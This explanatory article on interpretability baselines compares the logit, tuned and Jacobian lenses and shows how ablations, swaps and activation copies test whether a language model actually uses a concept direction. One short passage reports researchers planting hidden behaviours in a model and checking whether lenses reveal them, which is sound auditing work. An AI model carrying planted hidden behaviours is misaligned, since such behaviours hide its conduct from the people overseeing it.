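# Logit-Lens and Activation-Swap Baselines for Testing Whether a Language Model Uses an Internal Concept Representation

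## Reading a concept from a model and showing that the model uses it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers studying language models often find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that appears whenever a concept, such as spiders or the Spanish language, is relevant. They then conclude that the model uses this pattern to work out its answers, which can be wrong even if the pattern is real. To guard against this mistake, researchers can run comparison experiments called baselines. They repeat the reading or editing with a simpler pattern, a random pattern or a pattern for a different concept, and check whether the result changes.

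One prompt will serve as the example throughout: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The right continuation is 8. To get there the model has to infer that the animal is a spider, yet the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That makes it an intermediate concept, and a convenient one to look for, because a researcher who finds "spider" in the middle of the computation has not simply found an echo of the input or an early copy of the output. (A model could in principle jump straight from "webs" and "legs" to 8 by association. Whether it does is exactly the sort of question the tests are for.)

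### The residual stream and the unembedding

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token position it keeps one vector, a list of d numbers, where d is usually several thousand. This vector is the residual stream, written h. At the bottom of the stack it encodes little more than which token stands at that position. Each layer then adds to it twice: an attention block brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result after layer l as a running sum:

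$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and an activation is the value of $h$ at one layer and one position. Every layer reads from this sum, so anything an early layer computes and a later layer uses, such as the identity of the animal, must pass through it.

After the last layer, the model rescales h (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The row for "8" is therefore a direction in the residual stream, and the further the final h extends along it, the higher the score of "8". $W_U$ thus fixes what certain directions mean after the last layer. No such matrix exists for the middle layers, so researchers have to find the directions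 there themselves.

### Concepts as directions

The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, the inner product of v and h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to h makes the model behave as if the concept were more present. Barez and colleagues cite as supporting evidence that simple linear classifiers succeed across many models and concepts, and that researchers can change behaviour by moving activations along single directions. They also cite counterevidence, namely concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that rely on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. They also warn that a direction that turns a model's refusals on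 and off need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and the same caution applies to a direction for "spider".

Models may also represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and an edit along one slightly changes others.

Researchers have several main ways to find a concept's direction. They can train a classifier called a linear probe on labelled activations, for example from texts that do and do not involve spiders, and use its weights as the direction. A simpler method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation over prompts that don't involve the concept from the average over prompts that do. Gurnee and colleagues build some of their concept vectors this way. They take the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept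 and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and then work out what each entry, or feature, stands for.

Those three are learned directions, estimated from a sample of activations, so they reflect any peculiarities of that sample. If the spider prompts are also about legs, the difference of means will partly represent "legs", and perhaps "eight". The fourth source is a lens, which assigns a direction, called the lens vector, to every token in the vocabulary at every layer. It requires a token that names spiders but no labelled examples of them.

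### The Jacobian lens

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. A small change to h at layer l and position t passes through the later layers and changes the final residual stream at that position and the positions after it. The final change is roughly linear in the change to h, and the Jacobian is the matrix that maps the change in h to the final change. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l.

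This matrix differs from prompt to prompt. A single one mixes the general tendency of a direction to make the model say a word with whatever the prompt at hand happens to do with that direction. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

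For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they stop at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last one sometimes added noise. To apply the lens, they compute $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h)$ and sort the tokens by score. The sorted list is the readout, and the lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_l$.

A case with d = 2 shows what the extra matrix does. Let the row of $W_U$ for "spider" be (1, 0), and let

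$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.9 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lens vector for "spider" at layer l is then (1, 0) times $J_l$, which is (0.2, 0.9). "Spider" lies along the first axis at the output, but the direction at layer l that leads to it lies mostly along the second axis. Ignoring normalisation, an activation of (0, 1) at layer l scores 0.9 for "spider" under the J-lens. The same activation scores 0 under the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly and so uses (1, 0) at every layer.

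*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" enters the readout at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, then words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. The article notes that a list with "spider" in it looks convincing because we already know the answer.

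Unlike a probe, the J-lens uses causal information, because its vectors come from effects on the output. But those effects are averaged over unrelated text and hold only for small changes to the activations. Testing whether the spider direction matters for counting legs in this prompt requires changing it and observing the output.

### Three claims about one direction

There are four standard ways to change an activation h. Ablation removes the component of h along a direction. A push, also called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to h. A coordinate swap exchanges the coordinates of h along two concept directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and leaves the rest of h unchanged. An activation copy, also called activation patching, replaces all of h with the activation from another prompt, such as one about an ant.

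With these edits in hand, a researcher who has found a "spider" direction might be claiming any of three things:

1. The concept is readable: from h one can tell that spiders are involved.
2. The direction can change behaviour: moving h along it changes the answer.
3. The model uses the direction: in an ordinary run, with nobody editing anything, the answer depends on it. This is causal use.

The first can be true without the third, though people easily infer the third from it. Suppose h in an invented model has only three numbers, (a, b, c), and the remaining layers compute the margin of "8" over "6" as 2b + 5c. On every spider prompt h is (1, 1, 0), and on every ant prompt it is (−1, −1, 0).

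| Edit on a spider prompt | h afterwards | Margin of "8" over "6" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Change a to its ant value | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Change b to its ant value | (1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| Subtract the direction (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | −3 |
| Ablate the direction (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Copy h from an ant prompt | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 |

Claim 1 holds here, but claim 2 fails. A probe on *a* separates spiders from ants perfectly, but changing *a* doesn't affect the model's output because no later layer uses it.

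The direction (1, 0, 1) is more misleading. Reading along it gives a + c, which is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, so it too is a perfect probe. Subtracting it once moves that reading from 1 to −1, the normal value for an ant, and the answer flips to "6". Ablating it also flips the answer. Yet the model never uses this direction, because in ordinary runs the answer depends on b alone. The edits work only because they move c away from zero, its value in every ordinary run. Claims 1 and 2 therefore hold, but claim 3 fails. This problem is easy to spot with three numbers, but with several thousand, nobody knows in advance which combinations the model leaves unused. The activation copy avoids the problem because the model itself produced the inserted vector, so c stays at zero. However, it changes a and b together, so it can't show which of them changed the answer.

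Real models supply milder versions of both gaps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was evident but unnamed. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. So the same readable direction affected one behaviour and not the other, and a claim of use has to name the task it is about. (The edit left the passage itself alone, so the continuation may have drawn on the Spanish text directly.)

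An intervention can change a model's behaviour without showing that the model ordinarily uses the concept. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, added the lens vector for "lightning" across the user's turn, and asked what it detected. The model answered "lightning", and across 100 such concepts it named the planted one in most trials. Nothing in the unedited prompt had to do with lightning, so the experiment shows what the vector can do when someone adds it, but not whether the model relies on it anywhere else.

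A third experiment in the study is harder to classify. On 90 prompts of the spider type, the researchers took a difference-of-means direction for each intermediate concept and split it into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder still flipped the answer in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their unedited values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the lens directions. The remainder may still be a genuine earlier step in the ordinary computation, but the drop shows that an edit can succeed along one direction while later layers act on another.

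In the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. This is direct evidence for claim 2. It also supports claim 3 better than a push would, because "spider" was already in the activation before the swap.

### What else could explain a successful edit

Three rival explanations come up again and again, and each calls for its own baseline.

The learned direction may represent only an output word. Spiders and the number eight occur together in text, so the "spider" direction might partly encode "8" and the "ant" direction might partly encode "6". Swapping the directions would then change the answer without any reasoning about animals. More simply, a learned direction may only raise the score of a particular word. The baseline for testing this is the logit-lens direction for that word, which comes directly from the unembedding. If the baseline works as well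 as the learned direction, the learned direction's success is not evidence that it captures anything beyond the word.

A large enough edit in any direction will disturb later layers and can change the model's answer. The random-direction control tests for this by making an edit of the same size along directions chosen without regard to the concept. The control matters most when the reported effect is only a drop in accuracy or a change of tone. It matters less when the edit produces a specific new answer, because a random edit can easily stop "8" from being the top answer but is unlikely to replace it with "6". Gurnee and colleagues used this control when they suppressed the strongest lens directions while the model described its own stream of consciousness. The language of feeling and experience dropped sharply, while other perturbations of the same size left it near its usual level.

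Finally, swapping in any other concept might have had the same effect. Random directions can't rule this out, because a model's layers may respond far more strongly to directions that carry some concept than to directions that carry none. A fairer comparison uses another concept of the same kind. If swapping "dog" into the spider prompt gives 4, the edit carries information about the animal, but if it gives 6 again, the effect has some other cause. Gurnee and colleagues ran a control of this type with sentences that hint at a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Among the layers with meaningful readouts, ablating the lens vector for "France" in the earlier ones made the model name the forbidden country about five times as often. An edit of equal size against another concept of the same category had a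 significantly smaller effect.

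## What the logit lens measures

The logit lens is the cheapest way to attach words to an activation in the middle of a model. It needs no labelled examples and no fitting, because it reuses the steps that the model itself performs after its last layer:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens first normalises h. In many recent models, this means dividing h by the root mean square of its d entries, then multiplying each entry by a gain learned in training. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean of the entries before dividing. The division removes the effect of h's length, so h and 10h give the same readout. Without it, a longer activation would give a more confident prediction even if its direction were the same, and activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. The lens then uses $W_U$ to compute one score per token,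 the inner product of the normalised vector with that token's row. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In an example with d = 2 and no gains, the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "web" and (−1, 1) for "8". An activation of (3, 1) has a root mean square of √5, or about 2.24, so normalisation turns it into (1.34, 0.45). The scores are 1.34, 0.45 and −0.89, and the probabilities are 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07. Dividing by the root mean square changes how far apart the probabilities are but not the order of the tokens. The gains and the subtraction of the mean can change the order.

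Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make clear what quantity this is. Each layer adds an update $F_k$ to the residual stream, so in a model with L layers the final scores are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so its readout at layer l is exactly what the model would output if every layer above l added nothing. For the spider prompt, the readout could be "spider" at a layer where the model has computed the animal but not yet its number of legs.

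### The assumption about directions

Whether "spider" ranks first depends on the direction along which the model represents the concept. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) state the assumption that the concept already lies at layer $l$ along the direction it will have at the output. This is equivalent to setting $J_l$ in the J-lens to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

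A model doesn't have to satisfy this. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no built-in coordinates, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. An early layer could rotate the whole vector, and the model's answers would stay the same if later layers worked with the rotated vector and undid the rotation at the end, but the logit lens would return nonsense at the layers in between.

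The assumption holds as well as it does because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Ignoring the movement of information between positions, a small change at layer l reaches the output through the product

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l} = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{l+2})(I + F'_{l+1})$$

where $F'_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer k's update with respect to its input. Each identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, which carries the existing vector upward unchanged. If the $F'_k$ are small and only a few layers remain, the product is close to I and the logit lens is a good approximation. Over many layers, small departures build up. Suppose each layer turned every direction by 5 degrees in the same plane. Three layers below the output, the "spider" direction would be 15 degrees off, and its inner product with the "spider" row would keep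 97% of its size. Fifteen layers below, it would keep 26%, and eighteen layers below, nothing, although the concept would be present at full strength throughout.

### Where the method works and where it breaks down

Belrose and colleagues credit the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who in 2020 decoded the activations of GPT-2 at every layer and found that the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the method extracted little from GPT-Neo, another family of open models. Keeping the last layer in the calculation helped only partly. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo below layer 21.

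They also found failures that are harder to notice because the readout consists of real words. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. So when "webs" appears in the readout at the word "webs", it may only be a repeat of the input.

The lens also favours some words regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which measures how far apart they are and is zero if they are identical. For GPT-Neo it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model was 0.0068 bits. So a word can rank high in a logit-lens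 readout just because the lens ranks it high on any text.

Part of the trouble comes from a few coordinates that have extremely large variance at some layers but not others. Even after these were removed in Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among the remaining coordinates drifted steadily with depth, as one would expect if layers keep changing the coordinates they use.

How early the logit lens fails depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, includes a prompt whose completion must describe a ball game without the word "ball". In the middle of one model, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gives punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already ranks the right word first, though with low probability, and the J-lens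 mostly raises that probability. These are single readouts chosen as typical, so they only illustrate the range across models.

### Why a lens trained to predict the output skips the concept

The obvious repair is to learn the missing change of coordinates. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does this by applying a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ before the usual steps:

$$\mathrm{tuned\ lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

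Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The offset $b_l$ replaces the logit lens's assumption that later layers add nothing with a constant estimate of what they add. The tuned lens predicts the final output clearly better than the logit lens, and with far less bias.

But on the spider prompt the final output is "8", so the better a lens matches the output, the earlier it will rank "8" first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues show this on a prompt where the model has to identify Mars from a description and then give its color, "red". With the J-lens, "color", "Mars" and "red" reach the top in turn. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments below 58%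 depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% depth onward.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, offers the explanation that a fitted map learns what tends to follow at the output when a concept is present, including what later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation.

A map trained to predict the final scores can give very different results from the Jacobian, as an invented example shows. Let s be the strength of "spider" at the current position, and let c be a number at an earlier position. The final score is s for "spider" and 2c for "8", and in ordinary text c always equals s. A map that predicts the final scores from s alone therefore learns a slope of 1 for "spider" and 2 for "8", so it ranks "8" first. The Jacobian measures the effect of changing s while c stays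 fixed, which is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "8".

One mathematical result seems to cut against this. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here f(h) is the average final vector at the present and later positions. The reviewer's distinction requires that the two slopes sometimes differ. Yan and colleagues treat the final vectors as a function of one activation alone, but in the invented case the output also depends on c, and the slopes differ even if s is Gaussian. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian either, and the tuned lens has a different target, the distribution of the next token, so the reviewer's explanation still looks better.

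In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's output hardly depends on the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned offset in these layers, the tuned lens gave almost the same readouts as the logit lens. Its better predictions there came from the offset, which is the same for every prompt.

### Recovering concepts that the model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: multihop questions (like the spider example), associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that a single token can name, and they looked for it at one chosen position. A lens recovers the concept at k if the word is among its top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered. They scored each lens by the area under the curve of pass@k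 against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

Suppose k runs from 1 to 100 and a lens's best ranks for three concepts are 1, 4 and 30. Pass@1 is 1/3, pass@10 is 2/3 and pass@100 is 1. Each concept contributes 1 − log(rank)/log(100), which gives 1, 0.70 and 0.26, and the lens's score is their mean, 0.65. Dropping from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score as much as dropping from rank 10 to rank 100.

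The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. There the researchers read the activation just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token returns only punctuation. Gurnee and colleagues add that where the logit lens works, it captures much of the same content as the J-lens, and call it very useful in practice. On ordinary text, the logit lens's readouts begin to converge on those of the J-lens from about layer 62. Between layers 38 and 58 the J-lens often recovers concepts that the logit lens misses, and below layer 33 none of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts.

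The score counts only hits, so a lens isn't penalized for listing wrong words beside the right one. The concern is that it may list plausible words that correspond to nothing the model is computing. Chance hits are rare, since even 250 different random words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given concept only about once in 400 prompts. The score also accepts a hit at any layer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that an intermediate concept is probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the score may hide an advantage of the J-lens in earlier layers.

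The reviewer also doubts that corrected coordinates explain much of the J-lens's measured lead over the logit lens. The J-lens averages over effects on both the next token and later ones. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", several tokens before it can output that answer. The reviewer reports that variants of the J-lens that count only effects at the same position outperform the logit lens only slightly.

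Yan and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3-8B with the same six types of task. They built the lens from different subsets of position pairs and counted the consecutive layers, going down from the top layer, at which the lens's top-ranked token is the true next token. They also counted the layer-and-position cells in which an intermediate concept ranks in the top ten.

| Position pairs in the average | Layers with the right next token | Cells with the concept |
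|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| The 20% with the largest Jacobians | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping the later positions eliminated less than a tenth of the concept cells, so future tokens play a smaller role than the reviewer's account suggests, at least in this model and on this measure. The test has no logit-lens row for comparison, so it can't show how much of the J-lens's lead comes from correcting the coordinates.

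### Predicting the next token is a different test

An amateur replication on GPT-2 small and medium appears to reverse the result, but its target was the model's own top next token. At each layer, the experimenter recorded that token's median rank over 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with a near-tie at the remaining layer. In GPT-2 small, the token's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 under the logit lens but was in the thousands at early layers under the J-lens.

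This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weaker predictions as a feature, since they didn't design it to anticipate the output. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens first succeeded.

The experimenter also scored the tokens one to five places ahead, where averaging over future positions ought to help, and this result is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was still worse by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not change the next-token ranking. However, the experimenter scored only words that occur in the text, not concepts that the model computes but never outputs, so the replication leaves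 open whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

Predicting the next token poorly doesn't in itself make a lens better, either. In the table above, the J-lens variant that recovered the most concepts was also among the best at predicting the next token, and the variant without same-position effects was worst at both.

The replication also shows how a rank score can mislead. Deleting all but the largest 1% of entries in the J-lens matrices made the lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But its readouts were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts. Common tokens are often the right next token, so a lens can score well even if its output doesn't depend on the prompt.

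### What a word in the readout shows

If "spider" tops a logit-lens readout, the activation, after normalisation, points more towards the output direction for "spider" than towards that of any other token. On the spider prompt, this is decent evidence that the concept is readable, because the word appears in neither the input nor the output that follows. The evidence is much stronger if "spider" ranks low at the same layer on prompts about ants or bicycles, because this rules out the possibility that it ranks highly on every prompt. Neither observation shows that the model uses the concept to produce its output, and testing that requires editing the activation.

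Researchers still need such comparisons when they use a more accurate lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, applied each lens to the main directions in which training had changed the weights, and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. Replacing the logit lens with the J-lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after they combined the layers, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one behaviour, these controls showed that refusal words in the readout were a false detection.

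The absence of "spider" from the logit lens's output is weaker evidence than its presence. In the Gemma 3 4B example, the logit lens showed the concept several layers later than the J-lens did, so anyone using only the logit lens would have missed it in the layers between. The concept may also be represented at another token position, or its name may take more than one token.

Even with the J-lens, a property can shape the output without its name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts over the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same text.

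## Logit-lens directions as a control for learned directions

Researchers can use a lens vector to edit an activation as well as to read it, and the logit lens provides such vectors with no training. To push an activation towards "spider", they add a multiple of the row of $W_U$ for "spider". The only guaranteed effect of this addition is to raise the score of "spider" if it reaches the unembedding unchanged.

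Other directions cost something. Probes need labelled prompts, and the J-lens needs d backward passes through the model for every sequence of text in its average. With d = 5,000 and the usual 1,000 sequences, that makes five million passes. (Fewer will do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ten sequences already gave a J-lens that beat the logit lens.)

This makes the logit-lens direction a good control. If swapping the rows of $W_U$ for "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6 as often as swapping two trained probes does, there is no evidence that the probes contain anything the unembedding doesn't.

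If the probe directions outperform the logit-lens directions at a layer, they contain something that the words' output directions lack there. This result is more impressive at a layer where the logit lens reads out "spider" than at an early layer, where it mostly returns fragments and is a weak control. Even then, the result doesn't establish that the model uses the probe directions. In the invented model with h = (a, b, c), subtracting the direction (1, 0, 1) flipped the answer although the model never used that direction, so it would have outperformed any control that didn't change the answer.

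When the two edits tie, the cosine of the angle between their directions helps to explain why. If the cosine is near 1, the probe has recovered the word's output direction, and the edits are almost identical. If it is near 0, two different directions lead to the same answer. In both cases the model may well use the concept, and the tie shows only that the experiment could have been done without the probe.

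When the probe direction performs worse than the logit-lens direction, the most likely causes include too few examples, examples that differ in more than the concept, and an edit at the wrong layer. The task may also favor the logit-lens direction. For example, if success means getting the model to output "spider", the row of $W_U$ for "spider" is hard to improve on.

### Ablations and swaps in Claude

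Gurnee and colleagues ran this control on the J-lens. For each lens, they ablated the vector for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after. On multihop prompts, ablating J-lens vectors caused roughly twice as much divergence as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors.

They also swapped one intermediate concept for another along each lens's directions and counted how often the top answer became the one the new concept implies. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses at all three model sizes. On a set of 50 two-hop prompts, the J-lens swap worked in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

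The tuned lens is a real example of a tie between learned and logit-lens directions. Training makes it much better than the logit lens at predicting the model's output, but ablating its vectors changed the output by about as much as ablating the logit lens's vectors.

The swap result is stronger evidence than the ablation result. The ablation result is measured by KL divergence, which counts any change in the output, relevant or not. An ablation also removes however much of a vector the activation contains, so the edits can differ in size from lens to lens. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so an edit 41% longer would double it even if the two directions mattered equally per unit of length. The study also describes the ablation once as an edit at the readout position and once as an edit at every position. The second version would also remove copies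 of the concept at other token positions.

The cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors shows at which layers the lenses could give different results. Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between the logit-lens and J-lens vectors for the same token and averaged it over the vocabulary, numbering the layers as percentages of depth. The vectors are nearly at right angles from layer 0 to layer 33. The cosine climbs from near 0 to around 0.7 between about layer 38 and layer 58, and approaches 1 in the final few layers. Logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors, by contrast, have a cosine of around 0.9 throughout the first third of the layers.

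In the early layers, the J-lens vectors are confined to a small subspace and their readouts are as meaningless as those of the logit lens, so the right angles between the two lenses' vectors there don't show that the J-lens has found better coordinates. Further up, at a cosine of 0.7 (about 45 degrees), an edit along the logit-lens vector also moves the activation along the J-lens vector by 70% of the edit's length. This overlap may explain some of the successes of logit-lens edits in the upper layers, or some of those of J-lens edits. The two directions are still not interchangeable at this angle, since the lenses rarely agree on the top token in those layers.

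### Writing a word and changing what later tokens read

In Claude, the J-lens performed better in both comparisons. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that which method performs better depends on the kind of edit. The paper used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and a J-lens that others had already fitted to it.

Zahedi and colleagues used prompts from four tasks: naming a country's capital, the company behind a product, the opposite of a word, and the French translation of an English word. Each prompt contained five solved examples and then a new item, such as "France". They kept only single-token words and items that the model answered correctly. They edited the activation of one token at each layer in turn.

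The first edit was a push at the last token, where the model is about to answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d_w$$

Here $\hat d_w$ is the direction of the word w, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, the push is as long as the activation. The push succeeded if w, the answer to some other item, became the model's top prediction. On the France prompt, for instance, w might be "Tokyo".

The second edit was a form of swap at the item's own token. It removes the component along the old word o and adds s times as much along the new word n:

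$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d_o)\,\hat d_o + s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_o\rvert\,\hat d_n$$

Zahedi and colleagues set s to 2. They counted replacing "France" with "Japan" at the France token as a success if the model then answered "Tokyo", which it had to work out from the edited country. As a ceiling, they also copied the whole activation from a prompt about the new item.

| Task | Logit-lens push works from layer | J-lens push works from layer | J-lens swap at its best layer | Activation copy |
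|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to opposite | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

In this table, a push "works" from the first layer where it succeeds on at least 90% of items. The logit-lens push did best at layers 7 to 9, where it succeeded on every item, while the J-lens push succeeded on 0 to 7%.

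For swaps on the two factual tasks, the order reverses. At layers 20 and 21, the J-lens swap succeeded on 73% of country pairs and 45% of product pairs, while the logit-lens swap succeeded on 2% and 16%. Even at its own best layer, the logit-lens swap reached only 6% on countries. A random edit as large as the J-lens swap succeeded on at most 1%. Neither lens exceeded 7% on opposites and translations, a failure related to words with several meanings.

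Swaps along J-lens directions also worked more often than swaps along logit-lens directions on two-hop prompts. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for another state at the word "Dallas", this time with s = 4. The model gave the new state's capital in 92% of pairs with J-lens directions and 38% with logit-lens directions. For cities outside the United States, with countries in place of states, the figures were 98% and 25%. A pilot on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had similar results. The J-lens swap worked on 90% of country pairs and the logit-lens swap on 23%, while the logit-lens push worked from layer 6 of 26 and the J-lens push only from layer 21.

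Zahedi and colleagues explain the reversal by what each direction represents. The logit-lens direction represents the word in the form that the unembedding uses. When researchers add it at the last token, it passes through the residual connections with little change and raises the word's score. The J-lens direction represents the concept in a form that later layers tend to convert into the word. Adding it is useful at a token whose content later tokens will use, but it can have little effect at the last token because no tokens follow.

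In a toy example, an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). In ordinary text, the score of "Japan" is a at the same position and 3b at a later position, where the model uses b to retrieve the country. The logit-lens direction is the row of $W_U$ for "Japan", which is (1, 0). The J-lens averages over both positions and gives (0.5, 1.5), or (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1, so the cosine between the two directions is 0.32.

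We can compare edits of length 4 along each direction. At the last token, only a matters, so the logit-lens edit raises the score of "Japan" by 4 and the J-lens edit raises it by 1.3. At the country's own token, b matters because the model uses it at later tokens to find the capital. The J-lens edit raises b by 3.8, while the logit-lens edit doesn't change it.

The measured angles fit this account. In Gemma, the average cosine between the two directions for the same word was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. The J-lens push starts to work between layers 22 and 30, as its direction gets closer to the logit lens's. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the J-lens push also fails partly because of its size. The J-lens comes from derivatives, which describe small changes, while the push is as long as the whole activation, so the model may respond in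 ways that the derivative doesn't predict. Repeating the pushes at a tenth of the length and measuring the change in the word's score would help separate the two causes.

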